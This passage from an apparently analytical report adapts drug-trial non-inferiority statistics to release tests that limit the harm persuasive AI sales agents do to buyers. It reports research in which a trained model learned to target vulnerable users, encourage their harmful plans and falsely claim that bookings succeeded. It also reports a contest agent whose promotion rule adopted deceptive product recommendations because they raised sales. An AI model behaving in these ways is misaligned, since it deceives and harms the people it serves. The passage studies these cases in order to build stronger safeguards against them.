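FDA acknowledges that half is the usual fraction in heart trials partly because preserving more of the benefit would require impractically large trials. For antibiotics, which have much larger effects, the usual margin is 10 to 15 percentage points. In its comments on FDA's 2010 draft, EFSPI, a European federation of drug-industry statisticians, objected to choosing a fraction, calling the decision subjective and often poorly understood. It argued that ruling out a loss as large as M1 should be enough. Under that standard, a welfare gate would pass any agent that leaves people better off than no agent,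 even if it withholds nearly all of the benefit of honest advice.

The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) is stricter. If the aim is to show that a new drug isn't unacceptably worse than the old one, the margin can't be justified only as a fraction of the old drug's benefit, because half of a large benefit may be a large loss. If honest pension advice is worth $40,000 to someone, few people would call a loss of $20,000 tolerable. The agency also rejects choosing a margin just because a trial of feasible size can achieve it. Developers have less reason to do so than drug companies, since simulating more buyers costs much less than recruiting more patients.

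M1 comes from old trials, so the existing drug has to work as well in the new trial as it did in those. This is why ICH's *Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2000), a guideline for regulators in the European Union, Japan and the United States, deals with the margin and the historical evidence for the drug under one heading. If the existing drug did nothing in the new trial, a useless new drug would look just as good and pass. Regulators call a trial's ability to reveal a real difference assay sensitivity. FDA warns that careless trials have less of it. For example, patients who don't take their pills make the two drugs look more alike.

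A welfare gate has the same weakness, because if the simulated buyers ignore what the seller tells them, every seller looks harmless. The European Medicines Agency considers a trial with a third, placebo group the best design scientifically, but giving patients a placebo is often unethical. Simulated buyers don't raise that problem, so the developer can add three comparison runs to the test: one with no agent, one with an honest agent and one with a deliberately deceptive agent. If the gate doesn't block the deceptive agent, its other results are little evidence of whether an agent is harmful.

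### The smallest loss that matters

A developer can instead ask how large a loss has to be before a person would care about it. In medicine, this is called the minimal clinically important difference. The European Medicines Agency expects an acceptable loss to be smaller than that, and recommends consulting experts or patient representatives where clinical evidence is sparse. For the sales agent, a developer could ask shoppers how much worse a purchase would have to be before they regretted using the shop. If they typically say $1, the tolerance should be below $1.

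This works best when everybody loses about the same amount. An average loss of 50 cents can mean that each buyer loses 50 cents, which few would notice, or that one in 100 loses $50. Small amounts of money also add up in a way that slight discomfort may not. Over 10 million purchases, a loss of 50 cents each comes to $5 million.

### What a human salesperson would cost

People already accept some harm from persuasion, so another option is to allow an agent to cause as much harm as an ordinary salesperson does. Suppose a study finds that buyers who deal with human salespeople end up 40 cents worse off than they would with honest advice, with a confidence interval from 25 to 55 cents. Following the reteplase example, the tolerance would be 25 cents, the cautious end of the interval.

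Nobody can call the standard unrealistic if the tolerance matches the harm an ordinary salesperson causes. But the evaluator has to decide who counts as ordinary, and using a used-car dealer as the benchmark would give a very different tolerance from using a financial adviser with a legal duty to the client. Total harm also depends on how many people the agent talks to. If the agent only replaces salespeople, this tolerance keeps total harm about where it was, but if the agent also talks to millions of people who would otherwise have shopped alone, the same loss per conversation produces much more harm.

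### The cost of each mistake

A gate can make two kinds of mistake. In a false pass, a harmful agent reaches the public because the test missed the harm. In a false block, the gate refuses an agent whose harm is within the tolerance. Suppose a false pass would cost buyers $9 million before anyone noticed, while a false block would cost $1 million in delayed savings. Let *q* be the probability, given the test results, that the agent's true loss exceeds the tolerance. On average:

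Cost of releasing = *q* × $9 million

Cost of blocking = (1 − *q*) × $1 million

Releasing has the lower expected loss when 9*q* < 1 − *q*, or *q* < 10%. In general, the cut-off is the loss from a false block divided by the sum of the losses from a false block and a false release.

The sales agent in the opening example had an estimated loss of 30 cents, a standard error of about 18 cents and a tolerance of 50 cents. If the evaluator has no other information about the agent, *q* is about 13%, so the agent should stay blocked. If a false pass cost only $4 million, the cut-off would rise to 20% and the developer should release the agent. The example's 95% confidence limit corresponds to a cut-off of 5%, which makes sense if a false pass costs 19 times as much as a false block. The FDA's usual standard, a one-sided 97.5% confidence limit, implies a ratio of 39.

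This calculation determines how sure the evaluator has to be, but it takes the tolerance as given. Similar reasoning can set the tolerance at the loss where releasing the agent and blocking it are equally good. Suppose the agent would have 10 million conversations a year and save $2 million in staff time. An average loss of 20 cents per buyer would cancel the savings, so the tolerance is 20 cents. It falls to 10 cents if a dollar lost by a buyer counts twice as much as a dollar saved by the retailer.

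The savings have to exclude any money that comes from the buyers. Otherwise the retailer's gain from selling a worthless product would cancel the buyer's loss, and the gate would allow any amount of deception.

The four methods will often give different tolerances. Each depends on a different guess, whether about the right fraction, people's patience, human salespeople or future costs, so it seems sensible to use more than one method and choose the smallest tolerance.

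### Small losses that add up

A tolerance limits the loss in one comparison, but losses can add up over successive products. In medicine, this gradual decline is called biocreep. Drug Discovery and Development, a trade publication, gives the example of Drug A, which is effective in 80% of pneumonia patients. Under a margin of 10%, Drug B could be effective in only 72%. If each later drug has to match only the one before it, Drug C could fall to about 65% and Drug E to just over half. The same gradual decline occurs when the seller moves from honesty to recommending everything over ten releases.

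In practice, drugs shouldn't decline quite this fast. A drug that is worse by the full margin has only a 2.5% chance of passing a trial at FDA's usual standard, so a company can't count on using the whole margin each time. The risk is probably greater for AI agents, because a developer can run a very large simulation before each release and learn almost exactly how much its agent costs buyers. It can then adjust the agent until it sits just inside the tolerance.

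A fixed baseline prevents this drift, but keeping one is hard in medicine because patients and other treatments change over time, so old results may no longer apply. But a developer can store an old agent and run it again on the same simulated buyers as the new one. The developer has to do this at every release, because an update to the model that simulates the buyers may change how they respond to both agents.

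With a fixed baseline, if the third release improves buyers' results by 20 cents, the fourth could lose that improvement and still compare well with the original. A better rule would raise the baseline when a release is clearly better for buyers, but never lower it. The European Medicines Agency similarly prefers to compare a new drug with the best available treatment when the aim is to show that the drug is not unacceptably worse.

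### Why an average is not enough

Suppose an agent gives advice on savings. Of the people who use it, 98% end up with 2% more than under the baseline and 2% end up with 50% less. If they all start with the same amount, the average change is:

0.98 × 2% − 0.02 × 50% = +0.96%

The agent passes at any tolerance, including zero. Among a million people with $10,000 each, 980,000 gain $200 and 20,000 lose $5,000.

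A model can learn to treat a small group very differently without anyone intending it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to earn positive feedback from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about harmful things they wanted to do, such as taking drugs or stealing. The researchers described some users as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, and had them reward it for encouraging these plans. They described the others as independent and gave them better judgement.

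Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognise them from hints about their background and encourage their harmful plans, while behaving appropriately with everyone else. In other settings, where all users gave exploitable feedback, it learned to claim that failed bookings had gone through and to leave out the risks of harmful actions users were considering. This took only a few rounds of training.

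The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the models' test scores but barely reduced the harm. Using another language model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

The users were simulated and the researchers built the weakness into some of them, so the experiment can't show how often this happens with real people. Williams and colleagues argue that their results matter if even a small fraction of real users give this kind of feedback, which seems likely.

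A gate based on an average could easily miss an agent like this, because the agent harms so few people. If the developer simulates only sensible, independent users, the test won't show any harm. If the test measures welfare by satisfaction, the result may even improve, because the vulnerable users in the experiment were the ones who rewarded the model for harming them.

### Protecting the people who lose

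The most direct remedy is to set a separate limit for each group that might be at risk, such as lonely people or people with little financial knowledge, and require the agent to pass in every group. Since the population is simulated, the evaluator can create 1,000 vulnerable buyers instead of relying on the few who appear in the general sample.

However, somebody has to think of the group first. The vulnerable users in Williams and colleagues' experiment shared a personality type, so limits by age or income might have missed them. Testing more groups also makes an acceptable agent more likely to fail at least one test. If it has a 95% chance of passing in each of 20 groups, and the results are independent, it has only a 36% chance of passing in all of them.

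A floor for each person avoids the need to name groups. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, develop such floors for AI systems that make decisions affecting many people who disagree, for example about who should receive a donated kidney. They measure a person's welfare from zero, the result if the system chose at random. The system then maximises average welfare, subject to a minimum for each person. In one version:

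*W*<sub>i</sub> ≥ −0.05 × *B*<sub>i</sub>

Here *W*<sub>i</sub> is person *i*'s welfare and *B*<sub>i</sub> is the highest welfare any possible system could give them, so each person can lose at most 5% of their own best case. Other versions let nobody's welfare fall below zero, or set the minimum as high as everyone can reach at once, which gives priority to the worst off.

The researchers tried the method on the preferences of 2,387 people about chatbot responses. Both a system that maximised average welfare and the standard method of training on everyone's pooled feedback left some people worse off than random choice would have. This happened because these people wanted something different from the majority, not because anyone was trying to exploit them. Floors removed the harm beyond the chosen limit but lowered average welfare, and stricter floors lowered it more. Most of this loss came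 from a few people whose preferences were hard to accommodate without making everyone else worse off.

This constrains how a system is built, and the study isn't about persuasion, but the constraint is easy to adapt into a release test for persuasive agents. Let *D*<sub>i</sub> be the difference the agent makes to simulated person *i*, compared with the baseline. The rule blocks the agent if *D*<sub>i</sub> < −0.05 × *B*<sub>i</sub> for anyone. The evaluator can measure *D*<sub>i</sub> by running two copies of the simulated person, one with the agent and one with the baseline.

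Chance alone can make an agent appear to harm someone. Suppose the evaluator repeats each person's conversations until the standard error of *D*<sub>i</sub> is 10 cents. Among 10,000 people, the unluckiest one will appear to lose nearly 40 cents even if the agent harms nobody. A strict floor would therefore block almost every agent. The evaluator can solve much of this problem by using one batch of conversations to find the people who seem to do badly and a fresh batch to measure how badly they really do.

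A third remedy keeps a single average but gives more weight to those who lose. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, in their model, imposing floors is equivalent to maximising a weighted average in which people who would otherwise fall below their minimum get extra weight. A floor makes those weights as high as they need to be, but an evaluator who chooses them directly may set them too low.

The savings example shows how much this matters. The table assumes a tolerance of 1% and enough data to ignore uncertainty.

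| Rule | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | +0.96% | Pass |
| Average, with losses counted twice | −0.04% | Pass |
| Average, with losses counted three times | −1.04% | Block |
| Average of the worst-off 5% | −18.8% | Block |
| Separate limit for the vulnerable 2% | −50% | Block |
| Floor for each person | 2% of people far below it | Block |

The agent passes even when losses count double. Averaging the logarithm of people's savings, which economists often do to give more weight to people with less, also leaves a gain of about 0.6%.

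The average welfare of the worst-off 5% may be the best safeguard against unpredicted harms. Evaluators don't have to identify the victims in advance, and the average is less sensitive to one unlucky person than a strict floor. Limits for named groups are still useful where a particular weakness is well known, because the evaluator can then simulate enough such people to measure the harm precisely.

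### A rule with three verdicts

*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* contains one of the more complete release rules in print. Its "simulation gate" has cut-offs at pass rates of 95% and 80%, with a human reviewer for the cases in between. The tests come from a formal description of an industry's rules. For example, US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so the system generates cases just above and just below that amount. It also tests business calculations and tries to trick the agent. A language model then judges whether each response passes.

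An approved agent receives a signed certificate that covers one exact version of the code, the model and the description of the rules. A change to any of these invalidates the certificate. Agents with more freedom to act must pass more tests at a higher threshold. A welfare gate could copy both ideas. Tying approval to an exact version seems essential because a change in instructions can turn a harmless sales agent into a harmful one.

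Little evidence supports the thresholds. The paper calls them illustrative, nobody has checked them against actual accidents, and no agent in the pilot study reached 95%. The gate that would enforce them is still a proposed design, and the lead researcher founded the company that develops the platform. The scheme requires tests to cover at least 95% of the relevant regulations, but tests generated by the proposed method covered only 48.3% on average in the main pilot. These tests caught 40% of the faults that the researchers planted in agents.

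A pass rate also treats all failures alike. The paper describes an agent at a Vietnamese bank that processed 27 customers correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list. A pass rate counts a missed sanctions match the same as a wrong business ratio. The rule also makes no allowance for chance. Each test set in the pilot had 30 cases, and an agent that gets 90% of such cases right in the long run has about an 18% chance of getting at least 29 right.

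The middle verdict is still a good idea, and FDA's two margins suggest a way to build one into a welfare gate. FDA insists on M1, because a drug that fails to rule it out may have no effect at all. It allows some flexibility with M2, which is a judgement, and might accept a drug that has been shown to preserve 48% of the benefit instead of 50%. A welfare gate could likewise have an outer limit of 50 cents and an inner limit of 25 cents:

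- If the data rule out a loss of 25 cents, release the agent.
- If they rule out a loss of 50 cents but not 25, send it to a reviewer.
- If they don't rule out a loss of 50 cents, block it.

With 1,000 buyers on each side, the sales agent from the opening example could be costing buyers as much as 59 cents, so the gate blocks it. With 10,000, the figure falls to 39 cents and the case goes to a reviewer. The reviewer should first ask whether more simulated conversations would settle the case. Here they probably wouldn't, because the estimated loss of 30 cents is already above the inner limit.

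### The Milton experiment

Galat and Rizoiu wrote a more careful rule for Milton, their main agent in the *GLEE* contest. Four other agents tried out changes in randomised trials, so that a bad idea wouldn't damage Milton's ranking. Milton generally adopted a change from these trials only if it met five conditions:

1. The 95% confidence interval for the overall improvement was above zero.
2. The change wasn't significantly harmful in either of the two roles, such as buyer and seller.
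3. No type of game with at least 80 games on each side showed a loss of more than 0.02.
4. The results from the latest 12 hours pointed in the same direction.
5. The agents made no invalid moves.

Improvement is measured by Milton's own payoff, expressed as a percentile. A new method of setting prices in negotiations met the standard, gaining 0.071 over 21,168 games and improving results for both buyers and sellers. The researchers dropped a new bargaining method that did not meet it.

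The first condition is stricter than a welfare gate because it requires an improvement, whereas a gate allows a tolerable loss. The second is weaker than it looks because a harmful change can pass if it is tested on too few games for the loss to be statistically significant. The third partly corrects this by setting a numerical limit, but it applies that limit to the estimate with no margin for uncertainty.

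For persuasion, Galat and Rizoiu used a separate rule and ran a larger experiment. They fixed the design and analysis before seeing any results for sellers. The four test agents played the seller and always recommended good products. They also recommended 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the bad ones, with the share chosen at random. The buyers were a changing pool of other agents and humans. The experiment assigned 7,391 games of 20 rounds each, and the main analysis used 6,425 of them. The outcome was the share of rounds in which the buyer bought.

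Where the odds and prices made it rational to buy everything, recommending every product raised this share from 0.613 to 0.807, a gain of 0.194, or about half of what the theory predicts for a perfectly rational buyer. Where buying everything was irrational, the same policy lowered sales by 0.067. Buyers also learned from experience. When the seller recommended everything, they bought 78% of the time in the first round, but by the sixth round they bought no more often than with an honest seller.

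For each kind of game, the promotion rule was to adopt a level of deception if the lower confidence limit for its sales was above the projected sales of Milton's existing policy. Milton therefore started recommending every product in games where buying everything was rational. In free-text games where the seller didn't know what a good product was worth to the buyer, it started recommending 75% of bad products. It kept its existing policy in all other games.

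The practical gain was small. The existing policy already recommended about 9% of bad products on average and became fully deceptive late in some games. In a follow-up comparison, the new policy raised sales by only 0.038, with a confidence interval from −0.030 to 0.107. But the rule had worked as designed, by finding the policy that sold the most.

A rule based on the buyer's surplus would have given the opposite result. Sellers recommended every good product at all five levels of deception, so buyers had no more reason to buy good products from a dishonest seller than from an honest one. The extra sales were therefore presumably of worthless products, on which the buyer loses the full price. On that assumption, when it was rational for buyers to buy everything, a seller who recommended every product cost them at least 19% of the price per round compared with honest advice, or nearly four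 times the price over a whole game. At the low end of the confidence interval, the loss is still about 15% of the price per round. A welfare gate with honest advice as its baseline and a tolerance of 10% would therefore block the policy that Milton adopted.

Milton's rule used much better statistics than the enterprise scheme, with random assignment, a fixed stopping time and confidence intervals. It protected the seller because it measured the seller's result. It also happened to protect buyers where lying reduced sales, but it promoted lies that increased them. Galat and Rizoiu caution that success in the contest doesn't make deception desirable or safe in real products. A developer could test an agent's revenue or its users' satisfaction just as rigorously and truthfully report that the agent had passed.

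## Statistical power and the risk of passing a harmful agent

A release test that measures the right thing can still be wrong by chance. Results vary from game to game, so a harmful agent may look harmless if it happens to meet a lucky set of buyers.

Galat and Rizoiu's persuasion experiment indicates how large this variation is. Their outcome, the share of rounds in which the buyer bought, runs from 0 to 1, and their standard error implies a standard deviation of about 0.31 between games. Suppose buyers' welfare varies as much on a scale of the same length, and a developer plays 100 games with a new agent and 100 with the baseline. The tolerance is 0.02 and the new agent's true loss is 0.05, so the gate should block the agent.

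The standard error of *D* is 0.31 × √(2/100), or about 0.044. Under the usual rule, the evaluator blocks an agent only if its harm is statistically significant, which for a one-sided 5% test means an estimated loss above 1.645 × 0.044, or 0.072. The estimates for this agent scatter around 0.05, and about 69% of them fall below this threshold, so the harmful agent usually passes.

Under the non-inferiority rule, the agent passes only if the lower confidence limit is above −0.02. Because the limit is 0.072 below the estimate, a harmful agent passes only if buyers appear to gain more than 0.052 from it, which happens about 1% of the time. But the rule also rejects most harmless agents, which pass only about 12% of the time.

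The table adds a third rule, which looks only at the estimate and ignores uncertainty.

| Rule, with 100 games per arm | Agent with a true loss of 0.05 passes | Agent with no true loss passes |
|---|---|---|
| Block if harm is statistically significant | 69% | 95% |
| Block if the estimated loss is above 0.02 | 25% | 68% |
| Pass only if the data rule out a loss of 0.02 | 1% | 12% |

The first rule rewards developers for testing less. With 25 games per arm, the harmful agent's chance of passing rises to 86%. With very large tests, the rule can reject agents whose loss is within the tolerance, because it compares the loss with zero instead. An agent with a true loss of 0.01, half the tolerance, would almost certainly fail a test with 30,000 games per arm.

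Adding the tolerance to the first rule doesn't stop it from passing models that exceed the tolerance. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) simulates a developer who replaces an old model unless the data show that the new one is worse by more than the tolerance. The new model was worse by slightly more than the tolerance in one group of test cases and better than the old one in all the others. With 512 cases per group, the developer released it 92.7% of the time when there was one group and 99.7% when there were 32. Under a non-inferiority test, the developer released it less than 3% of the time with either number of groups.

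Testing more groups made the first rule worse because statisticians who run many tests usually require stronger evidence from each one to avoid false alarms. When a rule blocks an agent only if a test finds harm, this correction makes harmful agents harder to block. The non-inferiority rule doesn't need the correction when an agent has to pass in every group, because a harmful agent would still have to pass by chance in the group it harms.

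Even with a 5% test, more than 5% of released agents can be harmful. Suppose that half of the submitted agents cause a loss just above the tolerance and the other half do no harm. With 100 games per arm, about 5% of the harmful agents and 12% of the harmless ones would pass, so roughly 30% of the released agents would be harmful. If the test were large enough to pass 80% of the harmless agents, that share would fall to about 6%. A small test therefore rejects more harmless agents and makes a pass weaker evidence that an agent is safe.

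### How many games are enough

The number of games needed in each arm is:

*n* = 2σ²(*z*<sub>α</sub> + *z*<sub>β</sub>)² / *T*²

Here σ is the standard deviation between games and *T* is the tolerance. The value of *z*<sub>α</sub> is 1.645 if an agent exactly at the tolerance should pass at most 5% of the time, and *z*<sub>β</sub> is 0.84 if a harmless agent should pass 80% of the time. For the example:

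*n* = 2 × 0.31² × (1.645 + 0.84)² / 0.02² ≈ 3,000

The developer needs about 3,000 games each with the agent and the baseline. The FDA's usual 97.5% standard would raise this to about 3,800 each. Galat and Rizoiu's main comparison had about 340 games per arm, and the smallest effect it could reliably detect was 0.067, more than three times the tolerance in the example.

Because the formula divides by the square of the tolerance, halving the tolerance quadruples the number of games. The formula also assumes that the agent's true loss is zero. If the true loss is *L*, the developer has to replace *T* with *T* − *L*. An agent with a loss of 0.01 then needs about 11,900 games per arm, while one that improves buyers' welfare by 0.02 needs only about 740. Developers can therefore reduce the number of games they need by making the agent better for buyers. If the sales agent from the opening example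 has a true loss of 30 cents and the tolerance is 50 cents, it has only a 30% chance of passing with 1,000 buyers on each side, and would need about 4,900 on each side for an 80% chance.

Whether this many games is affordable depends on the agent. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) reports 7,605 trials of AI agents for $227, or about 3 cents each, but puts the cost of a complex run with a leading model at $5 to $15. At those prices, 6,000 games could cost from $180 to $90,000.

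AI evaluations often fall short of this standard. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, examined 394 pairs of adjacent models on a public leaderboard. In 391 pairs, the data didn't support the claim that the higher-ranked model was better. Misranking two similar models may do little damage, but a gate has to make similarly fine distinctions, such as between a loss of 0.01 and a loss of 0.03.

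### Repeated games with the same person

So far, every game has involved a different buyer. If each simulated person plays several games, the results are no longer independent, because a gullible buyer tends to be gullible every time. Let *m* be the number of games per person and ρ the share of the total variation that comes from differences between people. The developer has to multiply the number of games by the design effect:

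1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

With 20 games per person and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 2.9, and the required number of games per arm rises from about 3,000 to about 8,600. A developer who overlooked this and played 3,000 games with only 150 people would believe an agent at the tolerance had a 5% chance of passing, when the real chance would be about 17%.

The true value of ρ could easily be higher than 0.1. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) had AI agents attempt the same questions up to 64 times and found values from 0.30 to 0.77. These values describe differences between questions, not people, so they are only a rough guide. If ρ were 0.3, the developer would need about 19,900 games per arm.

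The obvious solution is to use more people and have each play fewer games. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that spreading 400 trials over 100 questions instead of 10 cuts the standard error by 68%, if results vary much more between questions than between repeated attempts at the same question. Each new participant in a human experiment costs money, but adding a simulated person only requires another description, so a developer can usually afford to have each person play only once, unless the test is about how trust develops over many interactions.

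However, the new personas have to differ in ways that affect their choices. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, tests models with six wordings of each question but counts each question once, because the answers to the six wordings are correlated. Personas that differ only in name and home town may make similarly correlated choices and so add little independent evidence.

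Kaplan also compares a model with itself, which should show no difference apart from noise. An evaluator could check a welfare gate by running the baseline against itself many times and counting how often the measured harm is significant at the 5% level. If that happens in 17% of the comparisons, the evaluator is probably treating dependent games as independent.

Statistical tools for these tests are available. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) gives a non-inferiority test for clustered data, and *evalci* (2026) is a Python library that corrects standard errors for clustering and calculates sample sizes. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, shows how to separate the sources of variation in test results.

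### When simulated people influence one another

In a simulated market, buyers may read each other's reviews, compete for the same goods and warn one another about a seller, so an early rumour can change everyone's results. The independent unit is then the whole run of the market, however many buyers it contains. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, describes the similar mistake of treating a million data packets from one network simulation as independent, when they amount to "one experimental unit, observed a million times".

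Even identical agents change when they interact. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) created groups of eight copies of one language model that differed only in a private briefing. Some groups spent 30 rounds discussing how to divide a budget, while others had the same briefings but never talked. Before and after, all the copies took a short personality test that didn't mention budgets. Answers shifted more in the groups that had talked, by about 0.18 points per trait on the test's rating scale. Part of this came from generating text, since copies that wrote alone for as long also shifted, though somewhat less.

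Zheng and colleagues conclude that each interacting group is a single observation. A personality test is very different from a purchase, so the size of the shift in test results is weak evidence of how strongly buyers in a market would influence one another. But an evaluator who wants to treat interacting buyers as independent should have to show that they are.

Because of the design effect, the information in one run approaches that of 1/ρ independent buyers as the number of buyers in the market grows. If ρ = 0.1, even a market of a million buyers provides no more information than ten independent buyers. The example requires 3,000 independent buyers, so the developer needs about 300 separate markets per arm, no matter how large each one is.

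Published simulations often have few runs per condition. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compared eight sets of rules for a simulated market, with one run for each. In each run, 18 honest traders, all played by the same language model, bartered for 200 rounds while saboteurs gradually joined. The honest traders' total welfare ranged from 685 when traders could pay to punish each other to 1,556 when they could use a mediator. It was 1,209 when they could only communicate.

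Differences this large may well be real, but the smaller ones are hard to interpret. In a second set of single runs, Ng and Shen gave the saboteurs better and better instructions. The first version increased honest traders' welfare by 14.0%, and the final version reduced it by 13.3%. Ng and Shen suggest that the first saboteurs accidentally helped by giving the others more chances to trade. The increase could also be ordinary variation between runs, in which case the 13.3% drop could be too. Single runs can't distinguish between these explanations, and Ng and Shen list them as a limitation.

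*Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) is a better model for a release test. It reports 30 runs of the same simulated technology forum, each with a different random seed (the number that determines a program's random choices), and calculates confidence intervals from the differences between runs. Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, find that much of the literature still presents a few selected runs, with little information about how much the others varied. If a release test allowed this, a developer could present the run in which buyers happened to do well.

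### Rare harms and small groups

Some harms are so rare that a test may not contain a single case. If an evaluator sees no disasters in *n* independent conversations, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, because the chance of seeing none at that rate is about 5%. After 3,000 conversations without a disaster, the evaluator can rule out a rate above 0.1% with 95% confidence, but a rate of 0.1% would still mean 10,000 disasters in 10 million conversations. Ruling out a rate of one in a million would take about 3 million conversations without a disaster.

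Rare disasters can also make the main test unreliable. Suppose an agent is harmless except that it costs one buyer in 10,000 their savings of $10,000. The average loss is $1 per buyer, twice the sales agent's tolerance of 50 cents. But a test with 3,000 buyers has a 74% chance of including no victims. The evaluator estimates the standard error from the same buyers, so a sample with no victims also makes losses look less variable than they are. The confidence interval is then too narrow, and the agent passes. The chance of a false pass is therefore about 74%, while the evaluator thinks it is at most 5%.

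Zhang and colleagues avoid this by requiring the scores to lie within a known range. They point out that the smallest and largest values in the data don't establish such a range. In a shop, the price of the most expensive product might establish one. For financial advice, the range is so wide that the test would need an enormous number of conversations. It seems more practical to set a separate limit on how often severe losses happen and test it by counting them.

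Simulation helps here because the evaluator can choose which situations to run. If an agent can ruin people only when they ask about their life savings, and this comes up in one conversation in 100, the evaluator can run 3,000 conversations about life savings. If none ends badly, the rate of ruin is below 0.1% of those conversations and below 0.001% of all conversations. But the evaluator has to know which situations are dangerous and how often they arise in real life.

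Small groups raise the same problem in a milder form. A group that makes up 2% of 3,000 buyers has only 60 members. With 60 games per arm and the same standard deviation, the confidence limit is 0.093 below the estimate, so the test has only about a 10% chance of showing that a harmless agent doesn't lower this group's welfare by more than 0.02. For an 80% chance, the evaluator needs about 3,000 members of the group, the same number as for the whole population.

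Zhang and colleagues had this problem with a small model that recognises handwritten digits. They required each new version to be no more than 3 percentage points worse than the old one on every digit, but had only 35 to 37 test images per digit. Every candidate failed, including some that were slightly more accurate overall. With so few images and their cautious method, a new version would have had to beat the old one by nearly 38 points on each digit, which was impossible because the old one was already about 95% accurate.

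Adding more tests doesn't necessarily make a gate more reliable. In *The Price of Correlated Tests*, Pollanen (2026) calculates how many tests a model must pass for 99% of the models that get through to be good. In one setting, 8 independent tests are enough, but it takes 74 if the results have an underlying correlation of 0.3, and 5,182 if it is 0.5. With 5,182 tests, the gate rejects more than nine in ten good models. Tests on different groups of buyers could well be correlated if one language model plays all the buyers.

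### Trying again until it passes

An agent exactly at the tolerance has a 5% chance of passing. If the developer submits it ten times, with new games each time, the chance that it passes at least once is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40%.

A developer may make more than ten attempts. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Meta privately tested 27 versions on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, before it launched Llama 4. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, a developer had 100 candidates, all slightly worse than the tolerance, and could release any that passed a 5% test. The developer released a harmful one 97.5% of the time. Dividing the 5% among the candidates, so that each had to pass a 0.05% test, reduced this to 3.0%.

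Versions of the same model tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, so trying several of them may be less likely to produce a lucky pass than trying as many unrelated models. Yang and Chen find that 27 related versions can require the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how similar their scores are. The similarity only reduces the risk if all the versions take the same test. If every attempt involves new buyers and new conversations, submitting an identical agent ten times gives it ten independent chances to pass by luck.

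A regulator could cap the number of attempts or divide the allowed error among them. With ten attempts at 0.5% each, the total chance of passing an agent at the tolerance is at most 5%. Each attempt then needs about 5,600 games per arm instead of 3,000, which is not an excessive increase for nine more attempts.

Either approach requires an accurate count of the tests a developer has run. The FDA's *Requirements for Submission of Bioequivalence Data; Final Rule* (2009) is a precedent from drug regulation. A company that wants to sell a generic drug has to show that the body absorbs it like the original, within set limits. The rule makes the company submit data from every such study it conducts on the formulation, so it can't run several and submit only the one that passed. AI developers are harder to supervise because simulations involve no patients or clinics that could reveal an unreported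 test.

Preregistration makes the count easier to check. The developer records the agent, baseline, population, tolerance and analysis before the test, and promises to report the result. Galat and Rizoiu did this with digital fingerprints and timestamps of their plan, which would reveal later changes, and they registered five deviations from it. A registered plan is useful only if someone checks that the test followed it. Galat and Rizoiu checked whether their agents had behaved as planned and found three faults. In one, Milton used randomised settings in some negotiations for about 32 hours when it should have used a fixed policy.

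Zhang and colleagues would also keep development and testing apart. Developers can try as many versions as they like on one set of data, but then have to freeze a single candidate and test it on new data. If the candidate fails, the old version stays in use. Testing a revised agent counts as a new attempt and requires more new data, unless the plan allowed for this from the start.

### Getting more from each game

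A developer would like to check the results during the test and stop once the agent passes. With an ordinary test, each check gives the agent another chance to pass, as retesting would. If the developer checks ten times at equal intervals, an agent at the tolerance has about a 17% chance of passing at one of the checks.

Sequential tests allow repeated checks without raising the error rate. In the version that the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1947, the evaluator compares two hypotheses: that the true loss is zero, and that it equals the tolerance. After each pair of games, one with the agent and one with the baseline, the evaluator calculates how many times more likely the results are under the first hypothesis than under the second. For error rates of 5% and 20%, the rule is:

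- If the ratio reaches 0.80/0.05 = 16, release the agent.
- If it falls to 0.20/0.95 ≈ 0.21, block the agent.
- Otherwise, play another pair.

In the example, the sequential test would need about 1,800 pairs on average for a harmless agent and about 1,300 for an agent at the tolerance, compared with 3,000 for the fixed test. The agent with a loss of 0.05 would usually fail after about 370 pairs. Bhardwaj reports similar savings when checking whether a change has made an AI agent less reliable. A fixed test needs about 109 trials, while a sequential one needs an average of 52 if the agent is fine and 34 if it has become worse. *Sequential Probability Ratio Test using Z-Statistics (SPRT-z)* (2026) adapts the method to online experiments, where a company can set the second hypothesis at the largest decline it would accept in a launch.

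E-values, a newer approach, also deal with repeated submissions. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, explains an e-value as a gambler's winnings in a game that is fair if the hypothesis under test is true. In a welfare gate, the hypothesis is that the agent's harm is unacceptable. The developer bets against it, starting with $1, and may release the agent after reaching $20. In a fair game, a gambler has at most a 5% chance of turning $1 into $20, however long they play, so a harmful agent has at most a 5% chance of ever passing.

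Winnings from successive independent tests multiply, as *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) explains for a developer seeking approval in several rounds. A developer who ends the first test with 20 cents starts the second with that amount and must multiply it by 100 to pass. Failed tests stay on the agent's record, so the number of attempts doesn't need a cap. This works only if the agent stays the same, because a changed agent is a new hypothesis.

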